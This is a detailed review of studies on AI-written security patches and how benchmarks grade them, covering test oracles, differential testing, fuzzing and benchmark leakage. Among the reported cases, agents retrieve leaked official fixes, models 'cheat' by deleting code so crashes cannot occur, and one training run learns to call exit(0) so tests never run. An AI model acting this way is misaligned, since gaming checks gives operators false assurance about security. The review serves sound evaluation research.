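Shellphish was the most cautious team. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to look for remaining crashes, then waited at least an hour before submitting to choose the patches that stopped the most proofs. In a six-hour challenge, the hour's wait lowered the score by up to half a point per patch. The fuzzing lowered it by about 0.04 of a point, which seems a small loss for a check that may catch an incomplete fix. All 11 of Shellphish's counted patches were accurate, though Zhang and colleagues caution that this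 may partly reflect which flaws it patched.

Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain took more risks, as both were willing to patch suspected flaws they had not managed to trigger. They limited the number of such patches and held them back, in Theori's case for at least 45 minutes and until other patches had succeeded. Most of their inaccurate submissions came in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the systems generated patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates, so the low percentages partly reflect redundancy and should not be read as rates of faulty repair.

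Submitting many patches worked reasonably well despite the accuracy penalty. Theori had 43 inaccurate patches to Trail of Bits' 5 and still scored slightly more points for patching. The accuracy multiplier reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points over the whole final. Without it, Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits, by about 227 points to 220, and won the $3 million second prize instead of $1.5 million.

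The penalty for redundant patches had a less useful effect on 42-b3yond-6ug. Team member lkmidas recalls that the final rulings on duplicates came late and that the team hurriedly built two components to avoid the penalty, with little time to test them. The team then lost most of its patch points to a submission bug, possibly in those components. Its system had the second-highest score for finding flaws, behind Team Atlanta's.

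Reliability affected the final ranking more than caution or volume. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, largely because its system kept working throughout. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori almost stopped scoring partway through, probably after a Wireshark challenge that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory on its central machine and never recovered. A low total could therefore mean poor patches or a crashed system. The contest also had no separate score for deliberately withholding a doubtful patch.

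## Maintainers' own tests on 112 real bugs

In the AI Cyber Challenge, people had to read the patches to find wrong ones that had passed every automatic check. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review of this kind as usually reliable but too labour-intensive for today's backlogs. Checking patches for old bugs often takes less work, because developers tend to add a test along with their own fix. In October 2026, Le and colleagues at Northwestern University used these maintainers' tests to judge patches for 112 real bugs. Patches from the best model they tried stopped the known crash for 90.2% of the bugs but passed the maintainers' tests for only 60.7%.

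### Four checks on each patch

The 112 bugs come from 84 open-source projects. Sixty-two are in Go, 25 in Rust, and 25 in C or C++ programs such as PHP and the text editor Vim. Most proofs of vulnerability for the C and C++ bugs are files that crash the program. For Go and Rust, each proof is a short program that calls the faulty code. The researchers wrote 37 of the 62 Go proofs because the original reports had none.

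After the agent finishes, the harness rebuilds the project with the patch and runs the proof of vulnerability. It then runs the project's existing regression tests, adds the maintainers' test and runs the suite again. A bug counts as fully resolved only if the patch passes all four checks, but Le and colleagues report the results of the last three separately. In the main experiments, the agent could not see the official fix or the maintainers' test.

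Benchmarks of ordinary software bugs already used developers' tests in this way, notably SWE-bench, a collection of issues from real projects. Security researchers mostly did not use them. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) called such tests "PoC+" and found that no recent vulnerability repair system checked its patches against them. Shi worked on both studies.

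### Two patches for PHP's range() function

PHP's `range()` function returns the values between two endpoints, so `range(1, 4)` gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. Le and colleagues describe the proof of vulnerability `range(9.9, [])`, which passes a decimal number and an empty array. PHP stores each value's type as a number. The faulty code added the two arguments' type numbers and treated both arguments as strings if the total was high enough. A decimal number and an array reached that total, so PHP tried to read text from a value that was not a string, and crashed.

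PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check for mixed types. Le and colleagues compare this fix with a more defensive patch, which checks the types just before the unsafe read and raises an error unless both arguments are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing regression tests.

The two patches behave differently on `range(9.9, '0')`. PHP is supposed to convert the text "0" to a number and return a list of numbers. It does so with the official fix, but raises an error with the defensive patch. The maintainers' test makes this call and compares the result with the expected list, so only the official fix passes.

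The bug report that Le and colleagues cite is titled "range(9.9, '0') causes segmentation fault", which suggests that the valid call had been crashing too. If so, the defensive patch replaced a crash with an error and never restored the function. Le and colleagues call a fix that stops the proof from working but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too strong here, since an operator under attack might well accept an error in one uncommon call if it stopped strangers from crashing the server. The description better suits a fragile fix, which leaves the flaw in place.

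### Results for three Claude models

Le and colleagues tested three of Anthropic's Claude models once on each of the 112 bugs. All three models used the same open-source agent, OpenCode, and received instructions for building and testing each project but no proof of vulnerability. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed regression tests | Passed maintainers' tests | Stopped the crash but failed maintainers' tests |
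|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 87 (77.7%) | 109 (97.3%) | 49 (43.8%) | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 106 (94.6%) | 54 (48.2%) | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 106 (94.6%) | 68 (60.7%) | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

Le and colleagues conclude that models have improved much faster at stopping crashes than at satisfying maintainers, but their figures support this only if improvement is measured as the proportional fall in failures. From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, failures to stop crashes fell by more than half, from 25 to 11, while failures on the maintainers' tests fell by less than a third, from 63 to 44. The share of maintainers' tests passed rose by 16.9 percentage points, however, compared with 12.5 for the share of crashes stopped. The gap between the two rates has therefore narrowed, but an evaluator who looked only at crashes would still think the task was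 nearly finished.

The 33 patches that stopped the crash but failed the last check may have failed for different reasons. Some may leave the flaw open to another attack (residual exploitability). Others may break a function, as the defensive PHP patch does, and a few may be good repairs that differ from the official one. The study does not count these separately, so an operator can't tell from the 32.7% how many services would still be open to attack.

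Finding out whether a finished patch can be bypassed requires new attacks on it. The repair system in *P2Patch* (2026) attacks each patch it accepts. Across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, its attacks got past accepted patches in 41% of runs.

### Why regression scores changed so little

Each model's patches passed the regression tests for about 95% to 97% of the bugs. These rates are weak evidence that the patches were safe to deploy. Developers normally keep their existing tests passing, so the unpatched version of each project should also score close to 100%.

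Sonnet 4.0's patches passed the regression tests for 109 bugs and stopped the crash for 87, so at least 22 patches passed the tests without stopping the known crash. All 62 of its Go patches passed the regression tests, but 19 failed to stop the crash.

The tests also predate the fix and had missed the original bug, and some may never run the code that the patch changes. A failure is more informative than a pass, since it suggests that the patch broke something that used to work. Opus 4.7's patches failed the tests for six bugs and Sonnet 4.0's for three, but with one run per model, that difference could easily be chance.

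### How the harness changed the score

In two further experiments, Le and colleagues kept the model fixed at Sonnet 4.0 and changed the information that the agent received.

| Information added | Bugs | Stopped the crash | Passed maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test instructions | 25 in C/C++ | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
| Build and test instructions | 62 in Go | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
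| Build and test instructions | 25 in Rust | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| Proof of vulnerability | 62 in Go | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
| Proof of vulnerability | 25 in C/C++ | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

Build instructions mattered most in C and C++, where projects use many different build systems and an agent must build the program before it can test its patch. Go and Rust have standard commands for building and testing. The 20-point rise amounts to five more crashes stopped, but only two more patches passed the maintainers' tests.

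The proof of vulnerability had a larger effect in Go than in C and C++. With it, the agent stopped 16 more crashes, but only four more of its patches passed the maintainers' tests. A Go proof is readable source code that shows which function fails and how a caller uses it. The agent could also test its patch against the same program the harness would use to score it. In C and C++, the proof was mostly an unreadable file, and the bug report already contained a crash trace that pointed to the location. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the proof's format from that of the language, because all the Go proofs were source code.

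Replacing Sonnet 4.0 with Opus 4.7 raised the crash-stopping rate by 12.5 points across all 112 bugs, while showing Sonnet 4.0 the proof raised it by 25.8 points on the Go bugs. Two vendors' pass rates are therefore hard to compare unless both disclose what they gave the agent.

### Leaked answers and wrongly failed patches

The main experiments ran without internet access and with each project's change history removed. Le and colleagues also describe runs without such precautions, which used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.5.

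In one case, the agent had web search switched on while repairing a Go compression library. Its first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, and the fourth fetched the official fix. In another, the bug report for an HTML-cleaning library mentioned an earlier related bug. The agent looked up the earlier fix in the project's history and followed it almost line for line. Le and colleagues regard this as reasonable behaviour, since a human developer would do the same, and blame the benchmark for leaving the answer in the history. Worse, an early version of their own harness stored the official fix in a folder that the agent could read, and the agent's edits to PHP came out identical to that fix.

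The patches for the compression and HTML libraries passed both the proof of vulnerability and the maintainers' tests. Stricter tests do not prevent this kind of leak, because a copied official fix passes any test the official fix passes. Disabling web search is not enough either, because an agent with a command line can download the fix by other means. Le and colleagues instead cut the container off from the public internet.

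Leakage also affects benchmarks of ordinary bugs. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an audit that found leaked solutions in 32.7% of the patches that passed SWE-bench. Opus 4.7's failure rate in the table above is the same figure by coincidence.

Other faults in the harness made agents' work look worse than it was. The researchers had not known that Claude Code sent each command to a second, smaller model for a safety check. Their harness had no connection to that model, so every check timed out after about two minutes. At that rate, 15 commands would use up the study's usual 30-minute limit. The delay hurt most on large projects, where an agent needs many commands, and anyone reading only the scores would have blamed the model.

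Another fault caused the harness to fail an agent that had correctly repaired Fiber, a Go web framework. The agent had also extended an existing test to cover the repair. The maintainers' test changed the same part of the same file, so the harness could not insert it. Such collisions affected about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the relevant test files to their original state before adding the maintainers' version.

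These errors affect training as well as leaderboards, because developers also train models on the results. Passing a leaked answer rewards copying, and failing an agent because of a collision discourages it from writing tests. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites a production training run in which a model, asked to make all the tests pass, learned to call `exit(0)`, which ended the program before the tests could run.

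### Thirteen benchmarks and a reporting checklist

Le and colleagues looked for nine such weaknesses in the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed. Each of the five that researchers use with language-model agents had at least one. Six of the 13 left the full change history in place, where an agent might find the official fix. PatchAgent deleted the history from one copy of the code but left it in another that its agent could read. None of the 13 blocked internet access at the network level. Several also ran the project's tests on files that the agent could edit, so it could have passed by deleting a test.

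The survey examined how the benchmarks were built and did not rerun them. It identifies ways published scores could be wrong, but showing that agents could access the answer does not prove that any did.

Le and colleagues propose that every report on a patching benchmark include:

1. the exact prompt, with any instructions specific to a case
2. the agent's tools and the network access they allow
3. where the source code came from and what the evaluators removed from it
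4. the oracle, meaning which of the proof of vulnerability, regression tests and maintainers' tests a patch had to pass
5. an analysis of the failures by cause, so that readers can tell a wrong patch from a timeout or a fault in the harness

They also advise evaluators to publish scores with and without the proof of vulnerability and the build instructions. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* condenses much of this into questions for buyers, such as whether the agent had internet access and how the vendor counted timeouts.

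The checklist would have exposed most of the problems in the study, and following it takes little effort. However, it does not require reporting the time limit or the number of runs, which both affect how far a reader can trust a score. It also covers nothing after testing, so a system could meet every item without anyone having deployed a patch.

### Objections and later results

Le and colleagues accept that 112 carefully chosen historical bugs do not represent all software, and they do not claim that their pass rates apply elsewhere. They aimed to compare conditions while keeping the bugs and the harness fixed. This is a fair answer for the harness effects, but it is less useful to an operator who wants to know how often Opus 4.7 would fail on the flaws in their own backlog.

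They give a similar answer about the small number of runs, saying they place more weight on large, consistent shifts than on differences of a few points. Their example is the 20-point rise in C and C++, which came from five bugs and one run of each condition. The explanation for the rise is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The Go result is more reliable because it involves 16 of the 62 bugs.

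Some of the official fixes may have been in the models' training data. Le and colleagues argue that memory alone can't explain the gap between the two scores, because a model that recalled the official fix would pass the maintainers' tests too. They are right about the gap, but memory could still have raised the 60.7%. *PatchBench* compared patches from three newer agents with the official fixes on another public benchmark, SEC-bench, and classed about 25% as probably memorised because they were so similar. Similarity is imperfect evidence of memorisation, since there may be only one natural way to write a missing bounds check.

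The most serious objection is that a maintainers' test may reject a valid repair, because some of these tests check coding conventions or a particular design as well as the flaw. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found tests of conventions in SWE-bench and suggests excluding them when a benchmark is meant to measure only whether the software works. Security benchmarks have had the same problem. PatchEval's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that in July 2026 the benchmark's developers revised tests they had adapted from projects' own suites, because some accepted only a specific fix and rejected other patches that had removed the vulnerability.

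Le and colleagues reply that they took the tests from the official fixes and treat a pass as evidence, not proof, of agreement with the maintainers. They report no manual review of Opus 4.7's 33 rejected patches, so it is unclear how many were acceptable. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* argues that someone has to judge any departure from a reference fix against what the original issue required.

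Their guidelines also describe the maintainers'-test score as a lower bound on patch quality. That would be true only if every passing patch were correct, but the SWE-bench study found incorrect patches that passed all the developers' tests. The true share of good patches could therefore be above or below 60.7%.

All three models in the study come from one company, but other researchers have found a similar gap with newer models from two companies. *PatchBench* gave agents 213 flaws in C and C++ code, along with the proofs of vulnerability. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original proof for 97.2% of the flaws. The figure fell to 81.7% when the evaluators added variants of the attack, and to 59.2% when they also required the program to behave like one with a trusted fix. For Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the corresponding figures were 97.7%, 75.6% and 56.8%.

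Unlike the maintainers' tests, these stages distinguish patches that remain open to a related attack from patches that only change the program's behaviour. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original proof but failed a later check, 41 only added a guard near the crash. *PatchBench* deliberately selected flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, which makes such guards more likely to fail. The similarity between the final scores and Opus 4.7's 60.7% therefore does not mean that newer models have stopped improving.

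*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower best score, 28.33% among nine frontier models, but its agents had to find the flaws before repairing them. Even on repair alone, scores for the same system vary widely. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.3% on SEC-bench, which runs a single proof of vulnerability, 83.9% on PatchEval's revised tests, and 59.2% on *PatchBench*. The three benchmarks contain different flaws, so the oracle explains only part of that spread. Within *PatchBench*, the flaws and patches stayed the same, and the stricter oracle alone accounted for a 38-point drop.

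## AutoPatchBench: comparing a patch with a trusted fix

A maintainers' test covers only the inputs a developer thought to include. AutoPatchBench, a benchmark Meta (2025) released as part of CyberSecEval 4, tests far more inputs. It runs the patched program and a program with a trusted fix on the same machine-generated inputs and compares their internal state. In Meta's trial, one model's patches stopped the original crash for 73 of 113 flaws, but security experts accepted only five of those patches.

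### How Meta chose the flaws

The benchmark contains 136 flaws in C and C++ projects. Meta took them from ARVO, a dataset of more than 5,000 flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. For each flaw, ARVO includes an input that triggers it, the developers' patch, and a way to rebuild the project with and without that patch.

Meta kept a flaw only if it crashed the program consistently and left a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed. The developers' patch had to change the project's own code, not just the fuzzing code. The patched program also had to run without crashing on the original input and in a further round of fuzzing. Because every flaw came from fuzzing, the benchmark covers only flaws that crash a program and excludes others, such as a missing permission check that might let a stranger read private files.

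For 113 of the flaws, the cause lies within a single function. Meta calls this easier subset AutoPatchBench-Lite and used it for its trial.

### Four checks in order

The first two checks are that the patched project builds and that the original input no longer crashes it. A repair tool can run both checks itself and keep trying until they pass.

After the tool submits a patch, the harness fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes, using the fuzz target that exposed the flaw. This may reveal a new crash that the patch introduced or another way to trigger the original flaw. Rival teams' attacks served a similar purpose in the AI Cyber Challenge, but fuzzing doesn't require other teams.

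The last check is differential testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences. It can expose wrong patches that never cause a crash. *PatchBench*, the separate 2026 benchmark that also draws on ARVO, describes such a patch for mruby, a compact version of the Ruby language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into one array. A wrong number in the compiler left 15 arguments unpacked, so mruby treated the first argument as the array and crashed. The developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the first argument was an array. If that argument is an array, mruby still treats it as the whole argument list and silently computes a wrong answer.

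Meta's script uses a debugger to read both programs' arguments, return values and local variables. The tool may have changed a different function from the one the developers changed, so the script first has to find a point where the two programs can be compared. In the photo-site example, suppose the developers repair the function that reads the image header, while the tool repairs the one that writes pixels. Both functions run as part of a third, which loads the image. The script traces the two chains of calls back to that shared function and compares the programs' state in the function that calls it, after the patched code has returned.

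Some values differ for harmless reasons, so the script runs each input three times and ignores anything that changes between runs. It also ignores any field with "build" or "time" in its name, and it counts the two programs as matching if both run out of time. Each of these rules can hide a real fault. For example, the script would not notice if a patch corrupted a field called "timeout".

### From 73 patches to five

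For the trial, Meta wrote a simple repair tool. It showed a model the stack trace and the source code of the functions listed there, and asked it to rewrite one of them. If the result did not build or still crashed, the tool returned the error and asked again. With every model, about 60% of the flaws got a patch that passed the first two checks, and between 5% and 11% got one that passed all four. Meta gives counts for each stage for its own model, Llama 4 Maverick:

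| Stage | Patches left | Share of 113 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Built and stopped the original crash | 73 | 64.6% |
| Survived ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 | 38.9% |
| Matched the trusted fix in differential testing | 12 | 10.6% |
| Accepted by security experts | 5 | 4.4% |

The experts compared the developers' fixes with the 44 patches that survived fuzzing, and rejected 39 of the patches. Differential testing had caught 32 of those, but seven of the 12 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Help Net Security's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) reports that developers can also use the benchmark's tooling to reward models during training. At this error rate, more than half of the rewards would go to wrong patches.

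Differential testing passed all five good patches, but five is too few to show that it rarely fails a good one. A test that wrongly failed a quarter of good patches would still pass all five about 24% of the time.

The low scores are also partly due to the tool. The cause of a crash often lay in a function outside the stack trace, which the model could not edit. Models sometimes "cheated", as Meta puts it, by removing or altering code so that the crash could not occur, and did so more often after repeated requests in the same conversation. Meta suggests letting a model say that it cannot fix a flaw, but notes that this might lower its success rate, though an operator might gladly accept the lower rate.

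Newer systems do much better. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested them on the same 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. The best configurations in early 2026 correctly patched about 45 flaws, 12 more than the better of the two earlier laboratory agents. About 20% of their patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, roughly half the earlier agent's error rate.

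*PatchBench* applies similar checks to different flaws. On average, the 11 agents it tested stopped the original crash in 83.1% of cases and passed every check in 45.3%. The later checks also changed the ranking. With both models running in the same agent, OpenHands, GPT-5 stopped the crash for 96.2% of the flaws and Gemini 3.5 Flash for only 77.9%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash passed every check slightly more often, for 44.1% of the flaws compared with 42.3% for GPT-5.

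### Good patches that fail and bad patches that pass

Two correct patches can leave a program in different internal states. Both might reject the malformed image with the same error message, but one might first reset the stored width to zero. Nobody using the site would notice, yet a comparison of variables could fail that patch. *PatchBench* makes this objection to Meta's design and compares only the program's final output, such as a decoded image or a saved file. The paper reviews the 18 patches from one agent, Codex, that failed only this comparison, and finds that all 18 were wrong.

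A difference in behaviour between a patch and the developers' fix does not always mean the patch is wrong. The two may differ in behaviour that nobody specified, or the developers' fix may have changed something by accident. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites an audit of 877 plausible patches for ordinary bugs, in which differential tests flagged 260 as suspicious. Reviewers examined 77 of these, judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. An evaluator who counted every flagged patch as a failure would be treating those 51 undecided patches as incorrect.

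Bad patches can pass because the fuzzer never produces an input that exposes them. Ordinary fuzzing is designed to reach as much of the program as possible, so it may spend little of its ten minutes near the flaw. *PatchBench* adds ten minutes of directed fuzzing, which starts from the known trigger and stays close to its path. Directed fuzzing contributed a median of 33 new triggers per flaw, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing. Even so, a manual review found that, among patches from Codex and Team Atlanta's system that passed every check, about 7% left part of the cause in place. Meta's script also had nothing to compare for some flaws, because the original trigger never reached the code where the script was set to record the trusted program's state.

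Longer fuzzing would help, but it would require more computing. Meta's instructions for running the benchmark, *AutoPatch*, already recommend a machine with at least 80 processors and 8 terabytes of storage.

### When the trusted fix is wrong or missing

Developers' patches do not always fix the flaw. *PatchBench* describes a memory overflow in Skia, a graphics library. The commit that ARVO lists as the fix only changed how the program interpreted the fuzzer's input, so the old trigger stopped working but the overflow remained. Meta's filters would reject such a commit only if the extra fuzzing found the overflow again. For *PatchBench*, researchers read every reference patch, discarded the flaws whose patches did not address the cause, and removed unrelated changes from the remaining patches.

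A newly found flaw has no trusted fix. The first three checks still work, but differential testing needs something else to compare the patched program with. *PatchBench* suggests using the vulnerable program and running both on harmless inputs. This would reveal many accidental changes, but it would also flag changes that a correct fix makes on purpose, such as PyYAML 5.4's removal of the dangerous tags. The comparison doesn't help where the vulnerable program itself gives a wrong answer, as mruby could. An operator could still use the differences as a list of questions for a maintainer.

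### Security and function as separate results

When a patch fails AutoPatchBench's final comparison, the service may be open to attack or may merely behave differently. The failure alone does not show which, and neither does a failed maintainers' test. Separate results for security and function can distinguish the two cases.

VulnRepairEval, the benchmark built on working exploits, tests only whether a patch stops the exploit, so a patch that disabled the vulnerable feature would count as a success. Wang and colleagues tested 12 models on its 23 Python vulnerabilities. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped the exploit for five (21.7%), and the average was about 7%.

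Two models with similar pass rates also behaved very differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted a repair every time. DeepSeek V3 either reported no vulnerability or returned no patch for 20 of the 23 flaws. Its patches for the other three all stopped the exploit, although three is a tiny sample. Its reports of no vulnerability could still do harm, because an operator who was told that vulnerable code was safe would probably leave it running.

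*PATCHEVAL* tests security and function separately on 230 real vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. The best system in the original 2025 results, SWE-agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped the attack for 61 vulnerabilities and also kept the functional tests passing for 53 of those, or 23.0% of the full set. Requiring patches to pass both tests can reverse a ranking. DeepSeek V3 stopped more attacks than DeepSeek R1, 53 to 47, but only 41 of its patches also passed the functional tests, compared with 44 of R1's.

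In those runs, the system was told which function was vulnerable. Without that information, SWE-agent's total fell from 53 to 32. Feedback had an even larger effect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, without an agent, was given the reasons its patch had failed and allowed to try again for up to five rounds, its total rose from 52 to 122. The feedback included results from the tests that decided the score, so some of the gain may have come from fitting patches to those tests. Codex has since scored much higher on the benchmark's revised tests, so all these scores are out of date.

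*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, covering 319 patches for 64 Java flaws. One model wrote all the patches, about five per flaw, without being able to run the code. The paper identifies the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3.0 Flash in another.

| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and passed all functional tests | 79 | 24.8% |
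| Left the flaw open and failed functional tests | 164 | 51.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Left the flaw open but passed all functional tests | 33 | 10.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but failed functional tests | 1 | 0.3% |

The 33 patches in the fourth row are the most dangerous, because a project that ran only its functional tests would accept them. They were especially common for permission flaws, making up 35% of the patches in that category, though it had only 20 patches. None of the 40 patches for input-validation flaws was fully correct.

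The 51.4% figure overstates the damage to function, since a single failed test put a patch in that group. Al-Maamari also gives each patch a function score, the share of tests passed relative to the human fix, which averaged 0.832. Assuming patches that did not compile scored zero, the patches that failed functional tests still passed about 93% of them on average. Whether the remaining failures matter depends on which functions they affect.

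Only one of the 80 patches that fixed a Java flaw broke a functional test. In *PATCHEVAL*, eight of SWE-agent's 61 secure patches did (13%). In *PatchBench*, about 48 of the 174 Codex patches that stopped every known attack failed a functional check (28%). The systems, flaws and checks all differ, and *PatchBench* has the most demanding checks. A low rate of broken functions may therefore mean only that few tests could detect them.

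Al-Maamari also combines the two results into one score, weighting security and function equally. The 319 patches averaged 0.542, while an unpatched program would score about 0.5 because it still works but still has the flaw.

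## The 1Password study: old flaws left open and new ones added

In August 2026, the security research team at 1Password, which makes a password manager, published a study that sorted patches by whether they left the old flaw open, added a new one or did both. A combined score for security and function doesn't show an operator which of these happened. Two leading models tried to repair six recent flaws. Of their patches, 26.0% closed the flaw without causing other problems, while 53.9% left it open, added a new flaw or did both.

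### Six flaws and 6,480 patches

For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious flaws in open-source software whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths. The flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so their fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. One, Copy Fail, lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine gain full control of it. Another is a memory error in Chrome. The other four let attackers run code through the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI.

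The models were ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which worked through their makers' coding agents. Each model attempted each flaw in three modes. It either wrote a patch in one go, revised its patch with the help of a validator, or explored the code freely. The researchers also wrote nine prompts per flaw, which differed in style, detail and accuracy, and ran every combination 20 times:

2 models × 6 flaws × 3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 attempts = 6,480 patches

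A separate check of each attempt's record flagged 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix. The researchers left these out of the results. Even if all 400 had been clean fixes, including them would have raised the success rate only from 26.0% to 30.6%, so their exclusion does not explain why the rate was low.

Both models graded each patch, and the one that had written it did so in a fresh session. The published shares are averages of their grades.

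### Five outcomes

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) defines five classes of patch. Three of them count as security failures, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports a separate share for each of those three.

| Old flaw | Other effects | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | None (a clean fix) | 26.0% |
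| Closed | Wrongly changed the software's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Open | No new flaw | 49.3% |
| Closed | Added a new flaw | 2.3% |
| Open | Added a new flaw | 2.2% |

The success rate depends on which rows are added together. About 48% of the patches closed the old flaw, 46% closed it without adding another, and 26% closed it without adding a flaw or causing a service regression. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported an overall success rate of 47%, which it described as fully patching the flaw without introducing new problems. That rate is close to the 46% but nearly twice the 26% that also avoided service regressions.

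Some patches in the second row rejected valid inputs or subtly changed how the software read expressions. Others replaced a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones. 1Password counts this as a change in behaviour, but it can also weaken security, because a list of forbidden values lets through anything its author forgot to include, as PyYAML's blacklist did.

An attempt and its automatic checks cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude. If one patch in four is clean, each clean fix costs roughly $8 to $11. This excludes the cost of identifying the clean patch, which is probably far higher for flaws like these.

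### Every known route to the flaw

A patch counted as closing the old flaw only if it closed every known route to it. A patch that blocked three routes out of four was therefore classed the same as one that blocked none. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the models often showed "tunnel vision", repairing the code that the proof of vulnerability exercised and overlooking similar code elsewhere.

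An evaluator measuring residual exploitability has to list the known routes to a flaw and check the patched program against each one. The AI Cyber Challenge built its list from attacks submitted by rival teams. Mierczuk and colleagues had the official fixes, which showed where developers had needed to change the code.

It is reasonable to count a patch as a failure if any attack route remains, since an attacker needs only one. But an operator deciding how urgently to act would also want to know which route remains, because one that requires an administrator's password is much less alarming than one open to any visitor.

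### The fragile fixes in Spring AI

Because nobody can list every route, the study also looked for fragile fixes, and the Spring AI flaw shows what they look like.

Spring AI, which developers use to build applications around language models, includes a document store that can filter its contents by a property such as colour or country. To apply a filter, the store builds an expression in SpEL, a small language that can also call Java code, and passes it to an evaluator. Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) warned that an application was vulnerable if it let users supply the property's name. Instead of "colour", an attacker could send text that ended the name early and continued with a command.

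Both models often repaired this by escaping certain characters so that the evaluator treats them as ordinary text. This stops the malicious text in the proof of vulnerability from working, but the evaluator can still run arbitrary code, and an attacker might reach it with a character the patch missed or through a different input. 1Password's preferred repair replaces the evaluator with a restricted one, so a hostile expression can't do much even if it gets through.

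Escaping was an understandable choice, because the title of Spring's own advisory gives an "Unescaped Filter Key" as the cause. A developer in a hurry might well have written the same patch.

The study classed a fix as fragile if it tried to cut off the path to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. Graders made this judgement from the remaining code and did not need a successful attack. A patch with a known bypass should have gone into one of the classes for open flaws instead. A fragile fix may hold for years, or it may fail within months, as PyYAML's blacklist did. Evaluators could test whether fragile patches hold by attacking each one, as P2Patch's developers did with the patches their system accepted.

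Underhill reports that about 37.5% of the successful patches were fragile. Accounts differ on how many were robust. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* says that 17% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly, while Hoodlet told Underhill that about 17% of the clean fixes addressed the root cause, which would be 4% of all patches. The first account fits the other figures better, because if 37.5% of the clean fixes were fragile, about 16% of all patches were both clean and robust.

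### The effect of right and wrong guidance

Some prompts told the model what had caused the flaw or how to repair it, and some of this guidance was deliberately wrong. Underhill gives these "fix-success" rates from the August version of the study:

| Guidance | Fix-success rate |
|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% |
| None | 50.4% |
| Wrong | 15.2% |

The models often followed wrong guidance even when running the code produced evidence against it. Correct guidance raised the success rate by about 15 points, and wrong guidance lowered it by 35. At those rates, guidance would have to be right about 71% of the time to do as well as no guidance. A developer with only a hunch about the cause would do better to leave it out of the prompt, and Underhill reports similar advice from the researchers.

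1Password's current page gives a much less encouraging clean-fix rate of 31% with correct guidance, and 15% with wrong guidance. It does not explain how these figures relate to the August rates.

The August rates, including the 65.0%, probably count every patch that closed the old flaw, even those that changed the software's behaviour, rather than only clean fixes. Only 26.0% of all patches were clean, and rates of 65.0%, 50.4% and 15.2% could average 26.0% only if at least 69% of the patches came from prompts with wrong guidance. If the rates do count every patch that closed the flaw, correct guidance led to a closed flaw in 65% of attempts but to a clean fix in only 31%, so more than half of the patches that closed the flaw caused some other problem.

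The figures for wrong guidance don't fit this explanation as well. If 15.2% of patches closed the flaw and 15% were clean fixes, almost none of the successful patches changed the software's behaviour, yet more than 40% did in the study as a whole. 1Password may have compared a share of clean fixes (31%) with a share of closed flaws (15%). Or it may have changed its analysis, since its page mentions updates dated 26 October. Until this is settled, the fall from 65.0% to 15.2% is the safer comparison because both figures come from the same measure. Even so, 65% is not an operator's chance of getting a patch that is ready to deploy.

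Underhill reports that more detailed prompts also helped, raising the fix-success rate from 51.8% to 76.3%, but did little to reduce the number of new vulnerabilities.

### Errors in the grading

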